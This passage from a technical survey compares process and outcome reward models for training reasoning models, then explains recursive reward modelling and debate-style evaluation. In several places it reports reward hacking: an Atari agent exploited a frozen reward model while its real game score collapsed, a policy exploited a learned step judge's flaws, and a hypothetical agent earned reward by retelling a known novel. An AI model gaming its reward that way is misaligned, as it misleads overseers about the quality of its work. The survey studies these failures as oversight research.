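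Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. On a validation set, the ORM's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time but the outcome labels, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the final answer internally and compare it with the solution's, so a model trained to predict the outcome ends up checking the steps. This would also explain how the ORM reduced trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% among solutions that all had the right answer. When they trained the prompted model on solutions chosen by an ORM, instead of all solutions with the right answer, its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

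They also warned against generalising from this result. In school arithmetic, a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so the two kinds of label mostly agree, and a model can learn one from the other. The PRM also started from the ORM's parameters and learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions, so it isn't surprising that the two models behaved alike.

Sounder reasoning seemed to make the reward models' scores more useful. When the system skipped the 30% of problems where its chosen solution scored lowest, final-answer error fell about fivefold for the imitation model (from 14.1% to 2.7% with the PRM), but only about threefold for the model trained on final answers.

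### More labels and harder problems

Lightman and colleagues asked only which kind of supervision trains the better reward model. They fine-tuned their large models from GPT-4 and tested them on 500 held-out problems from MATH, choosing among up to 1,860 solutions to each. The PRM, trained on their 800,000 step labels, chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote, which needs no reward model. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions, even though a larger set also contains more convincing mistakes.

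Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The ORM had trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled uniformly, while the PRM's training solutions were mostly convincing ones with wrong answers. They therefore ran a second experiment on models with roughly 200 times less pretraining compute. They labelled the same solutions in three ways: the large PRM judged each step, the large PRM judged the whole solution, or a program checked the final answer. Step labels produced the best reward model at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM worked better than answer checking, probably because the PRM rejected solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

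This second experiment is the best evidence that step labels train better reward models. The same labeller produced the step labels and the whole-solution labels for the same solutions, and the step labels differed only in locating the first mistake. The labeller was a PRM, though, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have produced equally useful labels at the same cost.

It also let them measure how much active learning helped, meaning their practice of labelling mainly convincing solutions with wrong answers. They had a small reward model pick the solutions, 80% of them with wrong answers, and estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. They also tried retraining the small model as labels came in, but this was unstable and gave no further improvement.

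The PRM also kept its lead on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, which the models could not have seen in pretraining. It solved 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. In calculus, chemistry and physics, the ORM did worse than the majority vote.

The most obvious reason the two studies got different results is the amount of step supervision. Lightman and colleagues had step labels on about 75,000 solutions, nearly fifty times as many as Uesato and colleagues. Judging by their curves, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly what the earlier study found. Lightman and colleagues also used a more capable base model, but step labels helped their small models too, so capability alone can't explain the difference.

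Difficulty probably also matters. Most solutions to hard problems fail, so the label "wrong" carries little information, while the location of the mistake still carries a lot. Outcome labels also become less accurate as problems get harder. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts look for errors in solutions by twelve open-source models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and, on olympiad problems, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH. An ORM trained on answers to olympiad problems would therefore learn from many flawed solutions marked as correct. The warning Uesato and colleagues gave about their result seems justified, even within mathematics.

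### Using the scores as rewards

A reward model that selects good solutions may still work poorly for training. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, rewards from a small PRM improved accuracy on GSM8K by up to 33% relative to the starting model, but reduced it on MATH. Rewards from an ORM improved accuracy on MATH by up to 18% in relative terms, but reduced it on GSM8K.

The ORM in this experiment was unusual because its training label recorded whether a solution contained any incorrect step, not whether the final answer was right. Both reward models therefore learned from the same human step labels, and differed in whether they gave one judgement per solution or one per step. Pan and colleagues suggest that the ORM's holistic training helped with complex problems, and that their PRM may have been too small to understand difficult mathematics. Both explanations are plausible, but the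 experiment can't distinguish between them. Some of their other policies, trained on only one of the two problem sets, solved less than 3% of the test problems, so large relative changes may mean only a few more correct answers.

Neither Pan and colleagues nor Lightman and colleagues measured trace error. Lightman and colleagues did not train a policy against their PRM, and they graded the selected solutions only by their final answers. They argue that process supervision is more likely to produce reasoning that people can follow. This is reasonable, but their results don't test it. So the evidence on wrong reasoning comes mainly from Uesato and colleagues, who found that human solutions clearly helped and that step labels added little to what an ORM had already learned.

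### Beyond mathematics

The advantage of step labels looks weaker outside mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of reward model under the same protocol. One ORM and one PRM returned a score directly, while another ORM and another PRM wrote out their checks first. In mathematics, where they trained the models on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, the PRM that scored directly beat the ORM that did the same. Across 14 subjects that included law and other non-mathematical fields, those two models did about equally well. The PRM that wrote out its checks fell behind, and the ORM that wrote out its checks gave the most consistent improvement.

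Lee and colleagues give two explanations. One is that errors on single steps compound, and they found that the PRM performed worse as traces got longer. Their written-out PRM also stopped at the first step it marked wrong, so it couldn't give credit for later corrections. The other is label quality. Human step labels are expensive in specialised subjects, so the labels came from a language model. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted step labels in mathematics, the PRM that returned scores was particularly sensitive to the errors.

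The test also somewhat favoured ORMs, because it counted a selected solution as a success whenever its final answer was right. It would penalise a PRM for rejecting a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that PRMs trained on the kind of step labels developers can afford outside mathematics don't reliably select better answers, but not that stepwise judgement is worse at recognising sound reasoning there.

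Labelling steps by whether they follow coherently from their context, instead of whether they are correct in isolation, may help PRMs work outside mathematics. *ContextPRM* (2025) trains a PRM this way and reports improved answer selection in non-mathematical subjects where earlier PRMs had struggled. The ability to judge coherence probably transfers between subjects more easily than specialist knowledge does. But a coherent argument can start from a false premise, so a PRM that judges only coherence would miss some errors that process supervision is meant to catch.

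There is good evidence in mathematics that large numbers of accurate step labels train better reward models. Outside mathematics the evidence is mixed, and it is hard to tell how much of the problem comes from judging step by step and how much from poor labels.

### How well judges locate mistakes

*ProcessBench* tests a step judge directly, rather than by how well it selects right answers. It contains 3,400 solutions, and the judge must identify the earliest wrong step in each or say that there is none. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a judge that approves everything scores zero even if most of the solutions are correct.

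The table gives results from the benchmark's release in December 2024, with the experts' agreement for comparison. The PRM is the best of those tested, and the researchers had trained it on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. The other judge is OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that they simply prompted to find the mistake.

| Problem set | First three experts agreed on the error | F1, o1-mini | F1, best PRM |
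|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 93.2 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 59.4% | 88.9 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 87.2 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 82.4 | 44.3 |

Every judge did worse on harder problems, so how hard a step is to judge depends partly on how hard the problem is. If splitting a solution into steps removed most of the difficulty, these scores would probably have fallen less. The labels also mattered a great deal. The PRM trained on human labels averaged 56.5, while one trained on automatic estimates of whether each step would lead to the right answer averaged 31.5. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found that a PRM trained on pseudo-labels located errors very poorly, and that the best result came from a PRM with additional large-scale step supervision.

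Later benchmarks vary the task. *PRMBench* (2025) requires a verdict on every step, and *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) organises its tests by reasoning pattern. For *PRMBench*, a language model inserted errors into correct solutions from Lightman and colleagues' dataset, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes from its comparison any PRM trained on that dataset. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) uses 450 medical reasoning traces, half of them with an inserted error. Inserting errors gives researchers exact labels without an expert, but the errors may not resemble the ones models make. In another benchmark, described in *GPRM* (2026), judges look for the earliest critical error in the records of AI agents that shop online, act in a simulated household or answer research questions.

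*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding of the mathematical tests. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad and university competition problems. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a judge can't succeed by recognising the right number. A step also fails if it relies on a result without justifying it or depends on an earlier mistake.

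The best PRM scored 78.3 at finding the first error on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 on the harder problems, so a high score on easier problems is little guarantee of a high score on harder ones. On the harder problems, GPT-5 scored 69.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 39.3. These scores are a year old and more capable models have appeared since, so they are not a guide to what the best judges can do now.

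Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges fail mainly by approving almost everything. The scores they report for Llama 3.3 70B imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 10% of incorrect ones. A policy trained with such a judge would face little penalty for a plausible but invalid step.

### How much work a step takes

The strongest evidence that steps are not easy to judge comes from the annotators for *ProcessBench*, who had doctoral-level mathematical expertise. Zheng and colleagues told them to find errors, not to solve the problems, but the annotators still hesitated when they were unsure how a problem should be solved. This slowed them down and made their labels worse, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

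Even with that help, the experts often failed to agree. Three experts first examined each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of the five experts agreed on where the first error was. The agreement rates in the table cover only the solutions they kept, so they overstate how often experts agree. Discarding the others probably also removed the most difficult cases from the benchmark.

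The 1,860 step labels in *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours of work, including three rounds of review. That is about 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution. The annotators, most of whom had advanced degrees in mathematics, could consult the official solutions.

Lightman and colleagues had an easier job with MATH, but they still had to screen their annotators. Candidates labelled 30 test questions, and only those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time could continue.

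Work on grading proofs suggests the same. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most, was 0.76. None of the 20 language models tested in the study matched that kappa.

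These disagreements are partly about how many points to deduct for an error, which is a different skill from finding it. *RefGrader* (2025) similarly argues that a grader who can solve a problem one way may still be unable to award fair partial credit to an attempt that takes another approach. In its experiments, models that were asked to go through a proof step by step, list its errors and grade it in a single response did substantially worse than a multi-stage process that supplied several reference solutions. Telling a judge to proceed step by step was not enough, because much of the difficulty was in knowing what a correct argument would look like.

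### Comparing the two kinds of judgement directly

A single step nearly always takes less time to judge than the solution that contains it. This helps supervision only if judging all the steps gives a more accurate verdict than judging the whole solution with the same effort. For a proof, the two methods may hardly differ, because a careful reader looking for the first mistake already does most of what a step judge does, even if they report only that the proof is wrong.

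The results of Pandit and colleagues suggest that judges are weakest at the extra part of that work, locating the mistake. They derived whole-solution verdicts from GPT-5's step verdicts, passing a solution only if every step passed. GPT-5 scored 89.5 on whole solutions and 85.8 on individual steps, but 69.7 on naming the first wrong step. The smaller gpt-oss-20B scored 83.3 on whole solutions and 45.3 on naming the first wrong step. These models often detected that a solution contained a mistake but marked the wrong step. A PRM trained on those labels would penalise a sound step or reward the mistake.

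But this doesn't test stepwise against holistic judgement, because nobody asked the models for a direct verdict on the whole solution. Lee and colleagues come closer by using the same base models for their ORMs and PRMs, but they trained the two on different labels. Ling and colleagues found that ChatGPT approved nearly every solution it saw in full, which suggests an advantage for checking steps. However, their most successful step checks also removed irrelevant premises and added a worked example, so we can't attribute the improvement to splitting the solution into steps alone.

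A proper test would randomly assign the same judges to give either one verdict per solution or one per step, with equal time and no reference solutions, and would check both kinds of verdict against known errors. None of these studies did that. They show that step labels can make a better reward model in mathematics, and they give some reason to think that supervising reasoning improves it. It is still unknown whether a person or model that couldn't have solved a problem can reliably judge the steps of a solution, which is where process supervision would be most useful.

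## Step labels computed from final answers

Expert step labels are expensive, so many developers compute them instead. They have a model continue a solution several times from each step and count how often it reaches the known answer. A PRM trained on these counts scores every step, although no person or model judged whether any step was correct.

### The Math-Shepherd procedure

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to evaluate a position by playing on from it many times.

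The procedure starts from a problem with a known answer, a\*, and a solution that a model has written. To label step i, a second model, called the completer, receives the problem and the steps up to and including i. It writes N separate continuations, each ending in an answer aⱼ, and a program compares these answers with a\*. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches a\*, and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the share that do:

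soft label = (number of continuations with aⱼ = a\*) / N

The same happens at every step, so a ten-step solution with N = 8 needs 80 continuations. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained their PRM on the hard labels. The finished PRM predicts from the text alone, without the continuations or the correct answer, whether the completer would have succeeded.

The hard labels agreed with human labels on 86% of 160 hand-annotated steps of school arithmetic, using four continuations per step and a 70-billion-parameter completer. More continuations made the hard labels worse, because a bad step passes if even one continuation happens to reach the right answer. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 10% chance of doing so, the step passes 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight.

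The PRM was still useful. When it was used to choose among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter policy, the chosen answer was right for 44.5% of a sample of MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. With a different 67-billion-parameter policy, the PRM's lead over the ORM was only 1.7 percentage points. Reinforcement learning with rewards from the PRM raised a smaller model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while rewards from an ORM raised it to 31.3%. All these figures count right final answers, which the step labels also measure.

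### Step validity and step value

A continuation count estimates step value, the chance of reaching a correct final answer from a given step. It doesn't measure step validity.

The fraction problem from Lightman and colleagues has the answer 14. Suppose the policy correctly writes 5x = 2(3x − 7) but then expands it to 5x = 6x − 7. Of eight continuations, three keep the wrong equation and answer 7, while five correct the expansion and answer 14. Now suppose the policy starts a hard competition problem with a correct and useful substitution, but all eight continuations fail because the completer is too weak to finish the argument.

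| Step | Validity | Continuations that succeed | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x − 7 | invalid | 5 of 8 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Correct substitution in a hard problem | valid | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both hard labels are wrong about validity, and moving the threshold wouldn't help, since the invalid step has the higher count. Some of this is sampling noise. If 10% of continuations from a step succeed, eight attempts will still all fail 43% of the time. But even a perfect estimate of value would depend on the completer. A stronger completer might solve the competition problem from the same substitution six times out of eight, and might recover from the bad expansion every time.

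These labels are least reliable on trace errors. After "there are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12", a completer needs to do little more than repeat the 12, so nearly every continuation will reach the correct answer and the false step will be labelled correct.

Value is a better measure than correctness for some purposes, such as choosing which of several unfinished solutions to extend. A system making that choice should prefer the solution most likely to reach a correct answer, and should give a low score to a valid step that is unlikely to lead to one. Because the score measures the chance of success, it should not be read as the probability that the step is correct.

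### What the Qwen team found

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. The team, which works on Alibaba's Qwen models, had found that its own PRMs, trained on continuation counts, were poor at locating errors. They then trained PRMs from the same seven-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. They tested each PRM on *ProcessBench*, where it had to find the first wrong step, and on best-of-N selection with eight solutions per problem.

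| Source of the step labels | Training samples | F1 on *ProcessBench* | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators, Lightman and colleagues' data | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two rows that use the Qwen data give the cleanest comparison, because only the labels differ. Labels from a language model that read the steps were better training data for locating errors than labels from continuation counts. Human labels did better still with less than a third as many samples, but they were for different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

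Continuation counts worked best on easy problems. On school arithmetic, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's own counts scored 74.0, while the one trained on human labels scored 68.2. On the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, the scores were 19.8 and 44.3. This fits the worked case, since a weak completer often fails to reach the correct answer from a correct step in a hard problem.

The ranking changes when the PRMs are tested on choosing right answers. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's counts came first on that test, although none of the four beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N selection, which checks only final answers, makes a PRM that accepts bad reasoning look better than it is. As evidence, they use the *ProcessBench* solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. Averaged over the four problem sets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd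 data located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, and the one trained on human labels did so in 38.2%.

The rule for combining step scores also has to change. Multiplying suits scores that estimate whether each step is valid, but value scores all estimate, from successive points in the solution, the chance that the final answer is right, so their product counts the same doubt repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked better for PRMs trained on continuation counts, while the product and the minimum suited the other two kinds of label. But once the policy has written its answer, there is nothing left to continue, so the last score only predicts whether that answer is right, as an ORM's score does.

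To fix this, they kept a solution only if the continuation counts and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. This filter kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on *ProcessBench* as one trained on all the model judge's labels. Their released PRM of the same size, which used the filter on a larger dataset, scored 73.5. So continuation counts can contribute to good step labels, as long as they are combined with a method that reads the steps.

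### How much harder is it to learn from outcomes?

If step labels computed from outcomes can improve a policy, outcome data may contain most of what training needs. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a version of this. The usual worry is that outcomes give information only about whole traces, and there are too many possible traces to sample. With 20 steps and two options at each, there are 2²⁰ possible traces, or about a million.

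In their model, a policy takes H actions, and action aₕ in state sₕ earns a true reward r\*(sₕ, aₕ). Process data record every reward, while outcome data record only their total, R. The learner looks for a step reward function r̂ whose totals match the recorded ones as closely as possible:

r̂ = the r that minimises Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)², summed over the recorded traces

Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) for the same quantity computed with r̂. Their first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, up to a constant factor,

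|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n)

where n is the number of recorded traces and K is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage: it is the largest factor by which π reaches any combination of state and action more often than the policy that produced the data. Methods that learn from step rewards also need data in proportion to C. Outcome supervision is therefore no harder statistically, up to factors polynomial in H. These factors can still be large, since for a fixed error this bound on n grows as H³, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight.

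C can be far smaller than the number of traces. Suppose the state in the 20-step example records only how many steps the policy has taken, and the data come from a policy that chooses at random. A policy that always makes the same 20 choices takes each of those actions twice as often as the random policy does, so C = 2, even though it produces its one trace a million times as often.

The theorem assumes that the data were collected in advance and that the true reward function is among the candidates. Much of its strength also depends on different traces passing through the same states. In a language model, the state is normally the whole text so far, so two traces that have diverged never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering states and actions then amounts to covering whole traces. Outcome supervision may still be no harder than process supervision in that setting,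 because both depend on C, but either guarantee could require more data than anyone can collect.

More importantly for sound reasoning, the theorem assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards the developer cares about. If the developer wants every step to be valid, a check of the final answer doesn't measure that sum, and it would give the face-mask trace full marks. The theorem is about how hard it is to learn to succeed by whatever measure the data contain.

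### Rewarding the change in value

Jia and colleagues also examined rewards computed from continuations. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward if the policy takes step a in state s and a fixed policy μ continues from there. Let V(s) be the expected total if μ chooses that step as well. The advantage of the step is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage function of any policy μ can serve as a PRM, in the sense that the policy with the highest expected sum of advantages is also the best policy under the true reward. The advantages a policy π collects add up, in expectation, to J(π) − J(μ), where J is a policy's expected true reward. Since J(μ) is fixed, raising the sum means raising J(π). When the advantages are estimated, the guarantee weakens as the estimation error grows.

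Q has no such guarantee. They construct a case in which the policy that maximises the sum of Q falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum possible reward, and they count Math-Shepherd among the methods that rely on Q. An example shows how summing values can mislead. Two solutions start from a position with a 50% chance of success, and the figures give that chance after each of three steps.

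| Solution | Value after each step | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising, then fails | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 1.8 | 0.4 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.5 |
| Unpromising, then succeeds | 0.2, 0.3, 1 | 1.5 | −0.3 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.5 |

Summing the values favours the failed solution because it counts the same high early chance of success twice. Summing the advantages counts only changes in the chance of success, so the total is the final result minus the starting chance.

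Advantages also give more sensible labels in the earlier example. If all eight continuations succeed before the bad expansion and five succeed after it, the expansion gets −0.375. If none succeeds before or after the correct substitution, the substitution gets 0 and training doesn't penalise it. But an invalid step that leaves the chance of success unchanged also gets 0, so an advantage still doesn't measure whether a step is valid.

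Several methods obtain step scores from outcomes without generating continuations. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model on final answers, has it score each partial solution, and labels each step by how much it changes the score. Other methods build an implicit PRM. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), a step's score is β log(π_φ / π_old), where π_φ and π_old are the probabilities that a newly trained model and the previous policy give to that step, and β is a constant. Training makes the sum of these scores predict which of two whole attempts was better. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports that, for a related method, adding step labels did not further improve answer selection.

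PRIME applies the implicit approach during reinforcement learning and keeps updating the PRM from outcome labels as the policy changes. According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, it works only for tasks whose outcomes are simply right or wrong. Conditional Reward Modeling, the method in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), scores each step given the earlier ones and ties the scores to the final result. In three settings on MATH problems, it reached between 51.2% and 56.1% accuracy, compared with 50.9% to 52.1% for an ordinary PRM. Here too, a PRM's skill at selecting answers is weak evidence of its ability to locate mistakes, since the two implicit PRMs that Zhang and colleagues tested scored only about 31 on *ProcessBench*.

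### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step rewards

The best-known argument against PRMs in large-scale training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Four of the researchers behind Math-Shepherd were core contributors to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model that learned mathematics and programming without any step rewards. The first version, R1-Zero, received one reward for correct results and another, equally weighted, for following the output format. Programs checked the results by comparing final answers with a key or running code against tests. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

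DeepSeek had tried PRMs and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, because labels from models may be poor and labels from people don't scale. Third, a policy trained against a learned PRM will eventually exploit its flaws, and retraining the PRM takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considered PRMs good for choosing among finished solutions and guiding a search, but in its experiments their benefit in reinforcement learning didn't justify the extra computation. It cautioned that its failure didn't prove the approach unworkable.

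The algorithm that DeepSeek used instead samples 16 answers to each question and rewards each answer according to how its score compares with the group's average. Every part of an answer receives the same adjustment, so a bad line in a successful answer is reinforced as much as a good one. With enough problems and computing power, this crude credit assignment was enough to teach R1-Zero to recheck its work and try other approaches, but it didn't keep the reasoning readable. R1-Zero mixed languages within a trace, and performance fell slightly when DeepSeek added a reward for using one language consistently. Readability matters for process supervision because a step judge needs text it can follow.

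Unlike R1, some systems have kept step rewards. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rStar-Math, which trains a model on preferences between steps, and researchers have used implicit step rewards to train agents. These examples don't show how much the leading models of 2026 rely on step rewards.

### The answer key remains necessary

All these methods, including DeepSeek's, depend on a reliable check of the result. DeepSeek considers large-scale reinforcement learning an open problem for tasks that lack this check, such as writing. For those tasks, it used human-written training data and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

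Computing step labels from final answers still requires knowing which final answer is correct. Suppose a developer wants to train a system to review the evidence on iron supplements, and a completer finishes one partial review eight times. Five of the completed reviews recommend the supplement. The soft label is 5/8 if that recommendation is right and 3/8 if it is wrong, but the developer doesn't know which. Treating the majority as correct would measure the completer's consistency. The survey by Zheng and colleagues lists systems that replace outcome feedback with a model's evaluation of its own work or with consistency constraints, but the quality of the labels is then limited by the model's judgement.

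Labels computed from final answers assign credit for a known result to the steps that led to it, so they aren't available for an unsolved problem. A PRM trained on solved problems can still score the steps of an unsolved one, but someone has to evaluate the attempted solution by other means to find out whether those scores are informative.

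## How recursive reward modelling works

Some tasks have no answer key and are too hard for people to judge reliably by themselves. In recursive reward modelling (RRM), people would judge these tasks with help from AI systems already trained on easier ones. Leike, Krueger and colleagues presented RRM as a research direction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) and cautioned that it might not succeed.

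### Judging as the easier job

RRM builds on ordinary reward modelling, which trains a reward model on a user's feedback and then uses the model's scores to train an agent (a system acting on a learned policy). The user keeps giving feedback during training because an agent can learn to exploit a reward model that no longer changes. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari result in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned higher and higher predicted scores while its actual game score collapsed.

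The user judges outcomes and doesn't need to know which actions led to them, because reinforcement learning handles the credit assignment. So a user could train an agent to do something they can't do themselves, as long as they can recognise when it is done well.

This depends on two assumptions, which Leike and colleagues state. The first is that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough from data. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" may mean that evaluation takes less effort or fewer insights, or it may have its formal meaning in computational complexity theory.

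They acknowledge that the second assumption fails for some tasks, such as answering a yes-or-no question, where judging the answer is the same job as answering the question. They argue that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to write. That is plausible for many questions, but the *ProcessBench* annotators needed reference solutions to judge competition mathematics, even though every solution they read included its reasoning.

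### Each agent helps to evaluate the next

People can't always evaluate outcomes unaided. The work may be too technical (machine code, for example) or too complex (a corporate network), or its effects may take years to appear, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. RRM deals with such tasks by training a sequence of agents, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on:

1. The user evaluates A₁'s outcomes alone, and this feedback trains a reward model, which trains A₁.
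2. At each later step k, the user evaluates Aₖ's outcomes with help from Aₖ₋₁. This assisted feedback trains the reward model for Aₖ.

The evaluation assistant, Aₖ₋₁, helps the user evaluate Aₖ's work, which is a different task from the one Aₖ is learning. It might look up relevant information, summarise large amounts of data, interpret what is happening inside Aₖ, or solve a smaller problem that the user hands over.

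The main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To reward it without help, the user would have to read the whole of each novel. Instead, assistants summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, summarise character development and assess the flow of the prose. The user then judges the novel from their reports. The user trains these assistants by reward modelling too. Each assistant's task is easier than writing the novel, because it covers one aspect of the book and requires much less text. Leike and colleagues note that most educated people could do these tasks, but few could write the novel.

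The user may also struggle to evaluate the assistants' work. To tell whether a plot summary is accurate, for example, the user has to know the plot. Training the summariser may therefore require another assistant, perhaps one that summarises single chapters, which the user can read in full. The method is recursive because this process has to repeat until it reaches a task that the user can judge unaided.

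In practice, Leike and colleagues expect that developers might train all the agents together instead of one after another, so that each assistant practises on the kind of work it will have to help judge. The agents could share parameters or even be copies of one model. As the chain grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and has to trust assistants whose work they no longer check in detail.

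### What the recursion requires

For RRM to scale, the assistant's task must be simpler and narrower in domain than the task it helps to evaluate. Otherwise the user would need as much help to train the assistant as to train the agent, and the chain would never reach a task that people can evaluate without help.

The assistants must also cover everything that matters. If no one evaluates some aspect of the outcome, the new agent may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary and undesirable direction. Suppose the novelist's assistants check the plot, grammar, characters and prose, but not whether the story is original. An agent could then earn a high reward by retelling a well-known book. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits. This may help, but the user still has to judge whether the omissions it points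 out are real. Real-world results could also provide feedback, if they arrive in time.

The third condition concerns errors. Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes by Aₖ₋₁ lead to larger mistakes in the training of Aₖ. A simple model illustrates why this matters. Let eₖ be the error rate of the kth agent, and suppose each round of training adds a fresh error of 1% and multiplies the previous agent's error by a factor c:

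eₖ = c × eₖ₋₁ + 1%, with e₁ = 1%

If c is 0.5, the error never exceeds 2%, however many agents there are. If c is 1.2, it reaches about 26% by the tenth agent and keeps growing. Leike and colleagues hope to keep errors from growing by using several agents instead of one at each stage, or by training agents to look for and counteract mistakes. They don't claim to know whether this would be enough.

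The argument that recursive reward modelling keeps every agent in the chain aligned works like a proof by induction. The first agent is aligned with the user's intentions because the user could judge its work. If agent Aₖ₋₁ is aligned, its help lets the user judge the next agent, Aₖ, accurately, so Aₖ is aligned too, and the same goes for every later agent. The argument assumes that reward modelling produces an aligned agent whenever the feedback is good, and that errors stay bounded. The second assumption is needed because each agent is only approximately aligned, so errors could grow from one agent to the next, which can't happen in a mathematical induction.

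Leike and colleagues describe RRM as an instance of iterated amplification, a more general scheme proposed by Paul Christiano and others. In that scheme, a person works with AI assistants to do something neither could do as well alone ("amplification"), and a new system learns from the result. That system then becomes the assistant for the next round. In RRM, the assistants amplify the user's ability to evaluate, and the new system learns by reward modelling instead of by imitation or other supervised learning.

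### A plan and its largest weakness

Leike and colleagues also compare RRM with logical formulas, developing an analogy that Irving and colleagues had introduced in their work on AI debate. Let φ(x) be true if the user approves of behaviour x. Ordinary reward modelling then corresponds to the formula

∃x φ(x)

which reads "there is an x such that φ(x)". The agent has to find such an x, and the user has to check it. This resembles the search for a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding a round trip can take exponentially long with known methods, but anyone can quickly check a proposed one. Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly in this way form the class NP.

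One level of assistance corresponds to a longer formula:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

This reads "there is an x such that for all y, φ(x, y)", where x is the behaviour of the agent in training and y is the assistant's contribution to its evaluation. This confused a reader of the proposal, who had pictured one agent splitting the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 into 1 + 2 and 3 + 4 and passing these on, and could not see where "for all" came in.

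Leike replied with a different example. One agent proposes a plan x, and another proposes the plan's largest weakness, y. The user decides whether y is a weakness and how serious it is, and judges the plan accordingly. If the verdict is pass or fail, φ(x, y) is true when the plan passes. The first agent succeeds if the plan passes and the second succeeds if it fails, so the first has to look for a plan that would pass no matter which weakness the second proposed.

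The user doesn't have to consider every objection. If the second agent has found the most serious weakness and the user still accepts the plan, no lesser weakness would justify rejecting it. Suppose the first agent writes a review recommending iron supplements, and the second objects that the largest trial in the review was not randomised. The user can check how that trial assigned its participants and decide whether the recommendation still holds, without repeating the whole review.

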